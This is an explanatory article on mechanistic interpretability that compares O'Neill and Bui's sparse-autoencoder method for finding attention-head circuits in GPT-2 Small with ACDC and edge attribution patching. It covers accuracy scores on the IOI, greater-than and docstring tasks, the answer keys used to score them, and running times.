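# O'Neill and Bui's sparse-autoencoder method for finding language-model circuits, compared with ACDC

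## What is a circuit, and how does ACDC find one?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (May 2024), Charles O'Neill and Thang Bui proposed a fast way to find which parts of a language model carry out a given task. They tested it on three tasks whose workings earlier researchers had already mapped by hand. They reported that it recovered the known parts more accurately than the leading automated methods, including ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), and cut the running time from hours to seconds.

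The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. Most of the experiments use GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by today's standards, which is useful because a researcher can examine every component in turn.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

GPT-2 Small is a transformer that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, known as the residual stream. Each of its 12 layers reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. A layer contains 12 attention heads (144 across the model), followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

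Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key sets how much attention the first pays to the second, and the value is what passes between them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads of a layer work independently and that their outputs simply add up:

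new stream = old stream + output of head 1 + … + output of head 12

Because of this sum, an experimenter can replace one head's contribution to the total with a different one. The sum also connects every component directly to every component in later layers.

### Indirect object identification

A circuit is the subset of these components and connections that carries out one task. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The correct next word is "John", the name that appears only once.

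Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. They then worked backwards from the output, asking at each stage which heads fed the heads they had already found. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. Four of the classes matter for the comparison with ACDC:

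- Name movers look back from the end of the prompt at the names and copy the one they attend to into the prediction.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer the name movers away from the repeated name, which leaves "John".
- Previous-token heads copy information about a token to the position just after it. Other heads use this to notice that "Mary" has occurred before.
- Negative name movers push down the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the prediction, so that the model loses less when it is wrong.

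Two of the other three classes also detect the repeated name. The third, the backup name movers, takes over when the ordinary name movers fail. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the ordinary name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the output of each component outside it with that component's average output on prompts that contain three unrelated names and therefore have no right answer. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference. It did less well on a harder test, which removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, this should hurt both equally. But a search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. So the canonical circuit, which later work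 uses as an answer key, explains most of the behaviour but is probably incomplete.

Even so, researchers still use IOI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because its single-token answers make success easy to score, and partly because there is so much earlier work to compare against.

### Greater-than and docstring completion

The second test task also uses GPT-2 Small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible completion is larger than 32. The score was the total probability on valid end years minus the total on invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7%, and the circuit they found scored 72.7% when the rest of the model received input from a sentence with the start year changed to 1701.

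In this circuit, attention heads find the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs of the last four layers raise the probability of larger numbers. Hanna and colleagues name seven heads in their main text, but O'Neill and Bui count nine in their answer key.

Docstring completion was studied in a different model, a transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs, trained on English and Python code. The prompt is a Python function followed by the start of its documentation, which describes the arguments one by one. If the function takes `state`, `size` and `shape` in that order, and the documentation has covered the first two, the model should name `shape` next. The researchers who mapped this circuit by hand listed eight main heads. The ACDC team later judged that two of them play no part on these prompts.

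### How ACDC prunes a model down to a circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that people who found circuits by hand all followed much the same routine. They picked a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided what counted as a component, and then ran many patching experiments to discard whatever the behaviour did not depend on, which is the stage ACDC automates.

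Activation patching works as follows. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, one altered so that the task no longer applies, and stores the activations (the numbers each component outputs). Then the experimenter runs the original prompt with one stored activation swapped in. If the prediction barely moves, that activation carried little that the task needed. If the model stops favouring "John", it carried something important. ACDC applies this test to connections, one at a time:

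1. The user draws up the computational graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and chooses a threshold τ (tau).
2. The user supplies normal prompts and a corrupted partner for each. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template, and the corrupted versions brought in a third name. The program runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation.
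3. Starting at the output, the program takes each edge that enters the current node and cuts it provisionally. The receiving node now gets the sender's corrupted activation along that edge, while all other surviving edges still carry normal ones.
4. The program compares the resulting predictions with those of the full model. If the cut has made them worse by less than τ, the edge goes for good. Otherwise the edge stays.
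5. The program moves one node back towards the input and repeats, until it has visited every node.

The yardstick in the fourth step is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the full model gives each token t the probability p(t) and the pruned graph gives it q(t), the divergence is the sum of p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)) over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. With G for the full model, H for the graph so far and H′ for the graph without the edge on trial, ACDC removes the edge when

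KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

In one IOI run, Conmy and colleagues set τ to 0.0575. Suppose the pruned graph has a divergence of 0.30. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.34, ACDC removes it, because the rise of 0.04 is below τ. If removing the next edge would raise the divergence to 0.41, ACDC keeps that edge, because the rise of 0.07 is above τ. The threshold limits the rise from each removal but not the total, so many small rises can add up. ACDC also never reconsiders a removal, so the order in which it tests edges can change the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments.

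The third step determines ACDC's running time. Each trial cut requires a new run of the model on all the prompts, so the work grows with the number of edges. Conmy and colleagues' full graph for IOI has 32,923 edges. Of these, 28,512 join a head to a head in a later layer, since there are 66 pairs of layers, 144 pairs of heads for each pair of layers, and three inputs (query, key and value) to each receiving head. Doubling the number of layers would raise the 66 pairs to 276, so the model would need over four times as many tests, and each test would take about twice as long. Pruning avoids some tests, since a node that has lost every path to the output needs no further testing. A low threshold keeps more nodes connected, so the run takes longer.

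### What a sparse autoencoder does

O'Neill and Bui's method chooses heads without patching, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. An SAE has a single hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, and sets any negative strength to zero. Its decoder approximates h by adding up one fixed vector per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

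Training minimises two quantities at once:

loss = ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty for every active feature, and the constant λ (lambda) sets the size of that penalty. With λ at zero, the network can use any number of features to represent each vector. As λ rises, minimising the loss leaves only a few features active for any one input, and the hope is that each feature then stands for something recognisable. A model's raw activations are seldom this easy to interpret, because models tend to store many features across the same few neurons. SAEs for this purpose usually have a hidden layer much wider than their input and learn from millions of activations, but O'Neill and Bui's is far smaller.

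### Scoring a method against the answer key

ACDC and the competing method both return circuits whose size depends on a threshold, so comparing them at any single setting would be arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues therefore scored methods by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true circuit components that a method finds against the share of components outside the circuit that it wrongly includes, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

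In an example with six heads, A and B belong to the circuit, and a method ranks the heads A, C, B, D, E, F. Pairing each circuit head with each of the four other heads gives eight pairs. The method ranks A above all four and B above three of them, so it gets seven of the eight pairs right, and its AUC is 0.875. Random guessing would average 0.5. ACDC produces a separate circuit for each τ rather than a ranking, so Conmy and colleagues built its curve from many runs.

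A method can be scored on nodes (is this head in the circuit?) or on edges (is this connection?). Edge-level scores need care because true edges are rare. Conmy and colleagues' version of the canonical IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph. A method that wrongly includes just 5% of the other edges adds some 1,600 false ones, more than the circuit contains, and its AUC can still be excellent.

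The answer keys are also not fully reliable, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledged. People compiled them by hand, and they probably include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. Converting them into lists of edges took further judgement. For greater-than, the original circuit included so many early connections that they would have made up more than half the edges, and the team kept only those from the early MLPs.

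### The weaknesses ACDC's authors reported

ACDC had the best edge-level score of the three methods Conmy and colleagues compared on both IOI and greater-than, but the result depended heavily on the set-up. With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, its AUC on IOI was 0.869. Pruning by logit difference lowered that to 0.589, and patching with zeros instead of corrupted activations lowered it to 0.539, close to guessing. But zeros worked better on two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. There, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. Someone studying a new task has no known circuit to show which setting to trust, and O'Neill and Bui make this a main argument for a method that doesn't need a metric like KL divergence or logit difference.

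ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers. When the metric is logit difference, cutting a negative name mover raises the score, so the cut always passes ACDC's test. Conmy and colleagues found no negative name movers at any threshold with this metric. KL divergence should do better in principle, because removing the negative heads should make the circuit more confident than the full model and so increase the divergence between them. In practice, the effect of each edge was small enough to fall below most thresholds.

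Two IOI runs show the trade-off in choosing τ. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the canonical 26, but no negative name movers. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether the nine include previous-token heads. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and recovered both negative name movers and previous-token heads, along with other heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

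## How does O'Neill and Bui's method pick out attention heads?

O'Neill tried an earlier form of the idea in March 2024, in a forum post titled *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* The method used a vector-quantised autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses each input to one entry from a fixed list, so that a vector of 768 numbers becomes a single integer code. O'Neill ran GPT-2 Small on 500 IOI prompts and 500 other prompts and recorded one code per layer for each prompt. O'Neill then trained a decision tree, which sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from the codes alone which set each prompt came from.

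At first the other prompts were random internet text, which the tree separated from the IOI prompts without error. But the code that mattered most seemed to mean only that a name should come next. O'Neill then switched to near-copies of the IOI prompts in which a third person hands over the milk, so neither of the first two names is the right answer. On these the tree was right 89% of the time, and its most important code came from attention layer 8, which contains some of the S-inhibition heads. A recursive version of the search returned six attention layers, each with at least one head from the canonical circuit. However, all but one of the model's 12 attention layers contain such a head, which weakens this evidence.

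A commenter asked what a naive baseline would have scored. O'Neill agreed that the method needed a proper accuracy test and said one was in progress for individual heads. O'Neill's paper with Bui two months later keeps the integer codes and the near-identical negative prompts, but replaces the VQ-VAE with an SAE and the decision tree with a simple count. It also includes a naive baseline.

### From prompts to codes

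For each task, O'Neill and Bui go through six steps. The numbers here are for GPT-2 Small.

1. They write 250 positive prompts, on which the model must do the task, and 250 negative prompts, altered so that the task has no correct answer.
2. They run the model on all 500 prompts and store the output of every head, averaged over token positions. Each prompt now consists of 144 vectors, one per head, with 768 numbers in each.
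3. They train one SAE with 200 features on the vectors from just 10 prompts, half of them positive. The sparsity penalty λ is 0.02.
4. They run the vectors from all the prompts through the trained encoder. For each head on each prompt they record which feature is most active (the argmax), and the index of that feature is the head's code.
5. For each head, they count the codes that occur on at least one positive prompt and on no negative prompt.
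6. They convert the counts to a common scale with a softmax function and keep every head that scores above a threshold θ (theta).

The choice of negative prompts matters a lot. For IOI, O'Neill and Bui add a third name, as in the forum post. For greater-than, they ask for an impossible end date, as in "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 19", and for docstring completion they use argument names that do not match the function. The negative prompts are otherwise as close as possible to the positive ones, so a head that handles grammar or punctuation should produce much the same codes on both sets, while a head that does the task should produce different ones.

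Averaging over positions keeps the data small but discards information about where in the prompt a head acts. It can also hide an effect. If a head's output changes only at the last token of a 15-token prompt, averaging divides the change by 15. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists averaging among the method's drawbacks, along with the need to train an SAE and design the prompts by hand. The paper's own method treats the same head at two positions as two components.

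### An autoencoder without labels

The SAE trains without the labels "positive" and "negative", which the method first uses in step 5. O'Neill and Bui expect the difference between the two sets to appear in the codes anyway, because an SAE with few features must represent that difference to rebuild the vectors well.

But low reconstruction error depends mostly on whatever varies most, which may not be what matters for the task. In a side experiment, O'Neill and Bui trained an SAE with 100 features on greater-than prompts and plotted the results. The prompts separated almost perfectly by century but only loosely by the two-digit year, even though the year determines the right answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a similar problem on IOI. They trained SAEs on one name mover's queries, which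 encode both the repeated name and the non-repeated name. Both names affect the model's answer about equally, yet the SAEs learned clear features for the non-repeated names and few for the repeated ones. The signal for the non-repeated name was slightly larger, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank it, features for the repeated name appeared.

O'Neill and Bui also tried using the prompt labels to train the SAE, but this made the predicted circuits worse on IOI. They added a contrastive loss, a training term that pushes a head's representations of positive and negative prompts apart and pulls those with the same label together. One plausible reason for the worse result is that the term applies to all 144 heads, so it also separates positive from negative prompts in heads that have nothing to do with the task.

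### Why the autoencoder is so small

O'Neill and Bui's SAE is much smaller than those researchers usually train. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a separate SAE for each attention layer of GPT-2 Small. Most of these had 24,576 features for inputs of 768 numbers, and they were trained on hundreds of millions to billions of activations. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes SAEs of the same width for the same model, trained on a billion tokens. The extra width is meant to give each concept its own feature, and it partly works. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 features per layer and found a clear meaning for about 80% of them.

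O'Neill and Bui train a single SAE with 200 features for all 12 layers together, using 1,440 vectors (10 prompts times 144 heads). The SAE compresses its input to about a quarter of the original dimensions. They hypothesize that compression removes detail and leaves the broad differences between kinds of computation. They tried many settings and found that SAEs with fewer features than input dimensions worked best for finding circuits.

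On IOI and greater-than, accuracy fell as O'Neill and Bui trained the SAE on more prompts, and five to ten prompts gave the best results. The SAE therefore seems more likely to be sorting the outputs into rough groups, which takes only a handful of examples, than learning general facts about what each head does. If so, the codes are group labels, and O'Neill and Bui accept that it may be hard to say what any one code means.

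### Counting the codes

Let p be the set of codes that a head produces on positive prompts and n the set it produces on negative prompts. The head's score is either the number of codes in p that are not in n, or that number divided by the number of different codes the head produces overall:

u = |p \ n| / |p ∪ n|

Suppose a model has three heads, and an experimenter runs three positive and three negative prompts:

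| Head | Codes on positive prompts | Codes on negative prompts | Codes unique to positives | Softmax of the count | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 7, 9 | 4, 4, 2 | 2 (7 and 9) | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 1 (3) | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each count and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the final values add up to 1. The method would return heads A and C with a threshold of 0.2, and only head A with a threshold of 0.5.

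Head C separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly, whereas head A gives code 4 on both. Yet C scores well below A, because the score depends on how many different codes a head produces on positive prompts, not on how reliably those codes mark the task. A head that only signals that some name has occurred twice might behave like C. A name mover, whose output depends on which name it copies, could behave more like A.

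Dividing by the total number of codes makes A and C equal in this example. O'Neill and Bui tested this division because a head that also has many codes unique to the negative prompts probably just has varied outputs, whatever the task. Dividing slightly lowered accuracy on IOI and docstring completion and slightly raised it on greater-than.

The number of codes also depends partly on how the SAE divides the outputs. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on IOI prompts often split a simple two-way distinction, such as which name comes first, into many more than two features with no clear meaning. If that happened to head C, its single code, code 3, would become several codes and its score would rise, even though the head had not changed.

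The softmax doesn't change the order of the heads, so it doesn't affect AUC. It only puts the threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the softmax is exponential, thresholds are tiny in practice. The best one for IOI was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which roughly means keeping every head within 35 unique codes of the head with the most. O'Neill and Bui also tried a separate softmax for each layer, which worked worse. It inflates the score of a head with a single unique code when no other head in its layer has any.

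### The edge-level version

O'Neill and Bui also describe an edge-level version, which scores pairs of heads. If head A gives code 7 on a prompt where head B gives code 5, then (7, 5) is a co-occurring pair of codes. For each pair of heads, the method counts the co-occurrences whose code pair appears only on positive prompts. It ranks the head pairs by this count, keeps the top k, and gives each head one point for every remaining pair that includes it. It then applies the softmax and the threshold as before.

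In most experiments, k was half the number of pairs. Without a cut-off, all heads would get the same score, because each belongs to the same number of pairs.

In the three-head example, heads A and C have three such co-occurrences, B and C also have three, and A and B have two. Keeping the top two pairs gives C two points and A and B one each. C now comes first because this formula counts a code pair once for each prompt it occurs on. Elsewhere in the paper, O'Neill and Bui describe the total as the number of *unique* co-occurrences. Counting each code pair only once would put A first again. Under either reading, head B gets a point even though its code never changes, because it shares prompts with heads whose codes do.

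The result is still a list of heads. Unlike ACDC, this version never tests the connections between heads. It only records that two heads produce distinctive codes on the same prompts. In their circuit diagrams, O'Neill and Bui draw arrows by default from every chosen head in a layer to every chosen head in the next.

They also tried ranking pairs of heads by entropy, a measure of how evenly the co-occurrences are spread over different code pairs. This did no better than guessing on IOI.

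### What does the autoencoder add?

The forum commenter's question applies to the paper too, because there is a much simpler way to find heads that behave differently on two sets of prompts. This method ranks each head by the length (norm) of the difference between its average output on the positive prompts and its average output on the negative ones, longest first. It needs no SAE, codes or training.

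O'Neill and Bui first tested this baseline with 10 prompts, the number they had used to train the SAE, and it did clearly worse than their method on all three tasks. With more prompts it improved on IOI and greater-than, reaching an AUC of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on both at around 500 prompts. The SAE method at its standard settings scored 0.85 on IOI and 0.83 on greater-than when judged on single heads.

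The larger number is arguably the fairer one to compare. The SAE trains on 10 prompts, but the counting step can use all 500, and it needs them on the greater-than task. On IOI and docstring completion, 10 prompts are nearly enough for both steps, so the SAE does save data on those tasks. But the prompts come from templates, so a program can easily generate hundreds more.

The strongest case for the SAE is docstring completion, where the baseline got worse with more prompts. O'Neill and Bui did not establish why. They concluded that the baseline is useful as a first check but too unreliable to replace their method.

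The two approaches measure different things. Suppose a head writes a different name into the residual stream on each positive prompt. Its outputs may largely cancel in the average, so the baseline could miss it, but its count of unique codes would be high. Head C's output, by contrast, shifts in the same way every time, which the baseline would detect easily but the count would barely reflect. Combining the two approaches might work better than using either alone.

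Another useful control would be an SAE with random features. Similar vectors tend to have the same strongest feature even when the features are untrained, so a random encoder might produce codes that work nearly as well. O'Neill and Bui report no such test, and evidence from other uses of SAEs is mixed. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on IOI prompts with the decoder frozen at its random starting values, and these were much worse than ordinary SAEs for editing the model's behaviour. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with frozen random parts came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when a classifier had to recognise concepts from five features. O'Neill and Bui's use of their SAE is closer to recognition than to editing, so the second result may be more relevant.

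### A perfect score on compiled models

Like Conmy and colleagues, O'Neill and Bui tested their method on compiled transformers. They used a compiler called Tracr to build four, including one that reverses a list and one that sorts a list, and tried to identify which query, key and value components carried out each task. The method scored an AUC of 1.0 on all four.

This is weak evidence because O'Neill and Bui used their knowledge of the true circuit to make the negative examples. A compiled model does only one thing, so no prompt can switch its circuit off. They altered the activations directly instead. They added random noise to a component's output if its weights were all zero, which means it played no part in the program, and set the output to zero otherwise.

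After that, the circuit's components vary across the positive examples and are constant across the negative ones, while the other components do the reverse. Listing the components that are always zero on the negative examples would also give a perfect score. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled models, it patched every connection the same way, without using any information about which ones belonged to the circuit.

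O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the task was easy and that good results were to be expected. They see the results mainly as support for their explanation that the method works because the SAE assigns many codes to active heads. This explanation agrees with the three-head example, where head A came first because its output varied most on the positive prompts.

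## Is it more accurate than ACDC, and how much cheaper?

O'Neill and Bui report that their method beats ACDC on all three language tasks, except at edge level on docstring completion, where ACDC does better. Rather than rerun ACDC, they took its scores from Conmy and colleagues, who had run it in several ways, so the result depends on which run one picks.

The table gives the AUCs. The fixed row uses the SAE method's standard settings, and the tuned row uses the best settings for each task. For ACDC, "task metric" means pruning by a task-specific score, such as logit difference on IOI.

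| Method | Docstring, nodes | Greater-than, nodes | IOI, nodes | Docstring, edges | Greater-than, edges | IOI, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE method, fixed settings | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.914 | 0.856 | 0.840 |
| SAE method, tuned per task | 0.945 | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.863 |
| ACDC, task metric, corrupted activations | 0.938 | 0.766 | 0.777 | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
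| ACDC, KL divergence, corrupted activations | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, zeros | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.458 | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 |

For ACDC, O'Neill and Bui's results table includes only the task-metric scores. The SAE method with fixed settings beats those scores on greater-than and IOI but scores lower on docstring completion. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC beats even the SAE method's tuned scores at node level on all three tasks. At edge level, it beats them on docstring completion and IOI but scores lower on greater-than.

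The main chart in O'Neill and Bui's paper shows ACDC's average score over the two metrics. On greater-than nodes, for example, 0.890 and 0.766 average to 0.828, just below the SAE method's 0.832. That average is the expected score for a user who picks the metric at random. Conmy and colleagues had advised against picking at random, calling KL divergence "the least flawed of all metrics we tried" and saying more researchers should use it.

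Some of ACDC's leads are small. On greater-than nodes, it beats the SAE method's fixed settings by 0.058, one standard deviation of the SAE method's score over five runs. Its leads on the other two tasks are about two standard deviations. The KL scores therefore don't prove that ACDC is much better, but they weaken the claim that it is worse. The SAE method is also competitive with subnetwork probing, an older technique that learns which components it can switch off. With KL divergence, subnetwork probing scored 0.928, 0.827 and 0.842 on the three node-level tests.

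### Would a user know which metric to choose?

O'Neill and Bui chose the task metric because they consider it closer to their method, which uses a single label per prompt. But KL divergence needs no labels, whereas logit difference requires someone to specify both a right and a wrong answer.

The task metric is also known to be flawed because ACDC can over-optimise it. Conmy and colleagues found small IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 3.5 for the full model. A circuit that does the task so much better than the model describes the model poorly.

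The best argument for O'Neill and Bui's method is still that a new task has no known circuit to check the results against. If the user patches with zeros instead of corrupted activations, ACDC's node-level score on IOI drops from 0.880 to 0.458, which is worse than guessing. The same change makes almost no difference on greater-than. The recommendation to use KL divergence is also based partly on its success with these same circuits, so its high scores here are not an independent test of that advice. Conmy and colleagues said that results varied too much between tasks to draw a general conclusion about the best method.

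Still, the user has a reason to prefer corrupted activations even without an answer key. The model produces these values on some prompt, whereas zeros may put it in a state it would never reach. KL divergence has also remained in use, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) runs ACDC with it on both IOI and docstring completion. With corrupted activations and KL divergence, ACDC's lowest score in the table is 0.853.

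The SAE method needs no metric, but it does need negative prompts, and its accuracy depends on which kind is used, much as ACDC's depends on the metric. O'Neill and Bui tried five kinds on the greater-than task. Sentences with an impossible end date worked best. Sentences with the start year changed to "01", as in the original study of the task, did worse, perhaps because the model still performs the greater-than comparison, with 01 as the start year. Unrelated sentences also lowered accuracy considerably. They could rank the five kinds only because they had the canonical circuit to score them against.

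The tuned scores depend on the answer key even more directly. O'Neill and Bui trained 100 autoencoders each for greater-than and IOI and 200 for docstring completion, searching for the number of features and the sparsity penalty that gave the highest node-level AUC. A user with a new task couldn't tune this way, so the fixed row is the better guide to what to expect. Tuning matters little at node level, where it slightly lowers the greater-than score. It matters more at edge level, where the greater-than score rises from 0.856 to 0.963.

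### Heads and connections are different targets

The edge-level columns measure different things for the two methods. ACDC's score measures how well it separates true connections from false ones. The SAE method still returns a list of heads, so its score measures how well that list matches the heads in the canonical circuit.

Someone who has found all the right heads in a circuit may still know little about which connections matter. In the docstring-completion circuit, for example, Conmy and colleagues got 464 edges when they connected the eight main heads in every possible way, whereas their version of the canonical circuit has 37.

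O'Neill and Bui defend the comparison by saying that both methods end with a set of heads, which can be checked against the canonical circuit. That argument would justify turning ACDC's circuit into a list of heads and scoring the list. They call their second version "edge-level" because it considers heads acting together rather than singly, but the ACDC numbers in their edge-level rows are Conmy and colleagues' scores for connections. In its largest wins, on greater-than and IOI edges with the task metric, the SAE method therefore had an easier target than ACDC.

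Other work confirms that the distinction matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They tested each circuit in two ways, keeping either only the connections ACDC had selected or every outgoing connection of the components involved. Keeping every outgoing connection made the circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

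The node-level columns are a fairer comparison, but they don't match exactly either. O'Neill and Bui score only attention heads. Conmy and colleagues' graph for the IOI curves has separate query, key and value nodes for each head, and a node for each MLP. Conmy and colleagues don't mention scoring whole heads separately, so ACDC's node-level AUC very probably covers all of these nodes. O'Neill and Bui write that the ACDC team mostly worked with whole heads and MLPs to save time, but that describes the run behind the team's main IOI diagram, not the runs behind the AUCs.

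This mismatch could help ACDC if the MLPs in the circuit are easy to find, or hurt it if ACDC prunes them. The docstring model has no MLPs, so its node-level scores give the closest to a like-for-like comparison. On these, ACDC scores 0.950 with KL divergence and 0.938 with the task metric, while the SAE method scores 0.915 with fixed settings and 0.945 after tuning.

Conmy and colleagues assumed the worst performance between the points on ACDC's ROC curve, which probably also puts ACDC at a disadvantage. The SAE method gives every head a score, so its curve should have smaller gaps between points.

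AUC also doesn't show which heads a method finds. O'Neill and Bui's IOI circuit includes both heads they identify as negative name movers, which ACDC finds only at very low thresholds, and they present this as a key advantage. However, their circuit has 40 heads and the canonical one has 26, so at least 14 of their heads are extras. ACDC's low-threshold circuit also had the weakness of including extra heads.

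### How much time does it save?

O'Neill and Bui give two sets of timings on a V100, an older data-centre GPU. In the main text, the process takes under 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small and under a minute for GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family. In the appendix, it takes under 3 seconds for GPT-2 Small and under 45 seconds for GPT-2 XL. They say ACDC needs several hours for the IOI task on GPT-2 Small.

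Conmy and colleagues report more varied run times. Their nine-head IOI run took 8 minutes on an A100, a newer GPU. Only some of the larger runs, which kept more than 10% of the edges, took several hours. They didn't expect circuits that large to matter much in practice, but these runs supplied most of the points on their ROC curves.

The sparse-autoencoder method takes 15 seconds, which is 32 times faster than a short ACDC run of 480 seconds and 720 times faster than a three-hour run. Using the appendix's figure of 3 seconds, it is 160 times faster than the short run.

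The factor of 32 in some ways understates the SAE method's speed advantage. Its 15 seconds cover every threshold, whereas ACDC's 8 minutes cover one. Trying 20 thresholds might take over two and a half hours with ACDC. The 8-minute run also treated each head as a single node, and splitting heads into queries, keys and values creates more edges to test. But ACDC uses its extra time to produce a map of connections, which the SAE method doesn't provide. Neither timing includes writing the prompts, and both methods need an altered version of each prompt or something close to it. For a single small model, preparing the prompts could easily take longer than the computation.

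The SAE method's time advantage should grow with model size. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, which gives it about 74 times as many head-to-head connections as GPT-2 Small. It also has about 18 times as many parameters, so each test takes roughly 18 times as much computation. On this rough estimate, ACDC's 8-minute run would take about a week. The SAE method has to process only about 17 times as much data, because there are eight times as many heads and each vector is twice as long. This is consistent with the rise from 3 to 45 seconds in the appendix. But O'Neill and Bui report only running times for GPT-2 XL, so we don't know whether the method finds the right heads in that model.

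### Other methods were already fast

ACDC was not the fastest method available in May 2024. Syed, Rager and Conmy had introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) in 2023. EAP estimates what patching would do, without carrying it out:

estimated effect of an edge = (sender's corrupted output − sender's normal output) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the task metric changes as the receiving component's input changes. If patching would shift that input by 0.2 in some direction, and the metric falls by 3 per unit in that direction, the estimated effect is −0.6. EAP runs one forward pass on the normal prompts and one on the corrupted prompts to get the outputs, then one backward pass to get all the gradients. After these three passes, it can score every edge in the model.

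O'Neill and Bui's method takes seconds where ACDC takes hours, but they acknowledge that EAP, the fastest method at the time, is about as fast as theirs. They compare their method with EAP on faithfulness but report no AUC for EAP, and leave a fuller comparison to future work.

EAP has two weaknesses that the SAE method avoids. It assumes that the metric changes linearly, so its estimates can be badly wrong. It also cannot use KL divergence, so users must choose a task metric instead. Before any patching, the divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and every edge appears to have no effect.

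A variant called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) addresses both problems by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input. With the usual five points, it needs a few times as much computation as EAP.

### Which methods lead now?

Published timings for IOI on GPT-2 Small vary with hardware and with what the researchers count, but in all of them EAP is much faster than a search. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) measured 4 seconds for EAP on an H100 GPU and 49 minutes for edge pruning, which trains a mask over all connections at once. Their hybrid, which uses EAP to discard weak edges and then applies edge pruning to the rest, took 26 minutes. Its accuracy was 0.759, slightly below the 0.772 of edge pruning alone and above the 0.698 of EAP, and it kept S-inhibition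 heads that EAP had missed.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) timed discovery and evaluation together in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit research. EAP took 66 seconds, EAP-IG 87 seconds and ACDC 55 minutes. They also compared each method's top 15 components with 15 canonical IOI heads. EAP and EAP-IG found nine of these heads, and ACDC found two. Seth and colleagues note that this result is weak evidence about ACDC's search, because ACDC produces a circuit of variable size, which they had to force into a list of 15 components.

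A method can be much faster than ACDC and still perform poorly. Information flow routes, a method that follows similar vectors through the model, needs no corrupted prompts. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), it handles 50 IOI examples in about 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. But it did poorly on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), the most thorough comparison so far.

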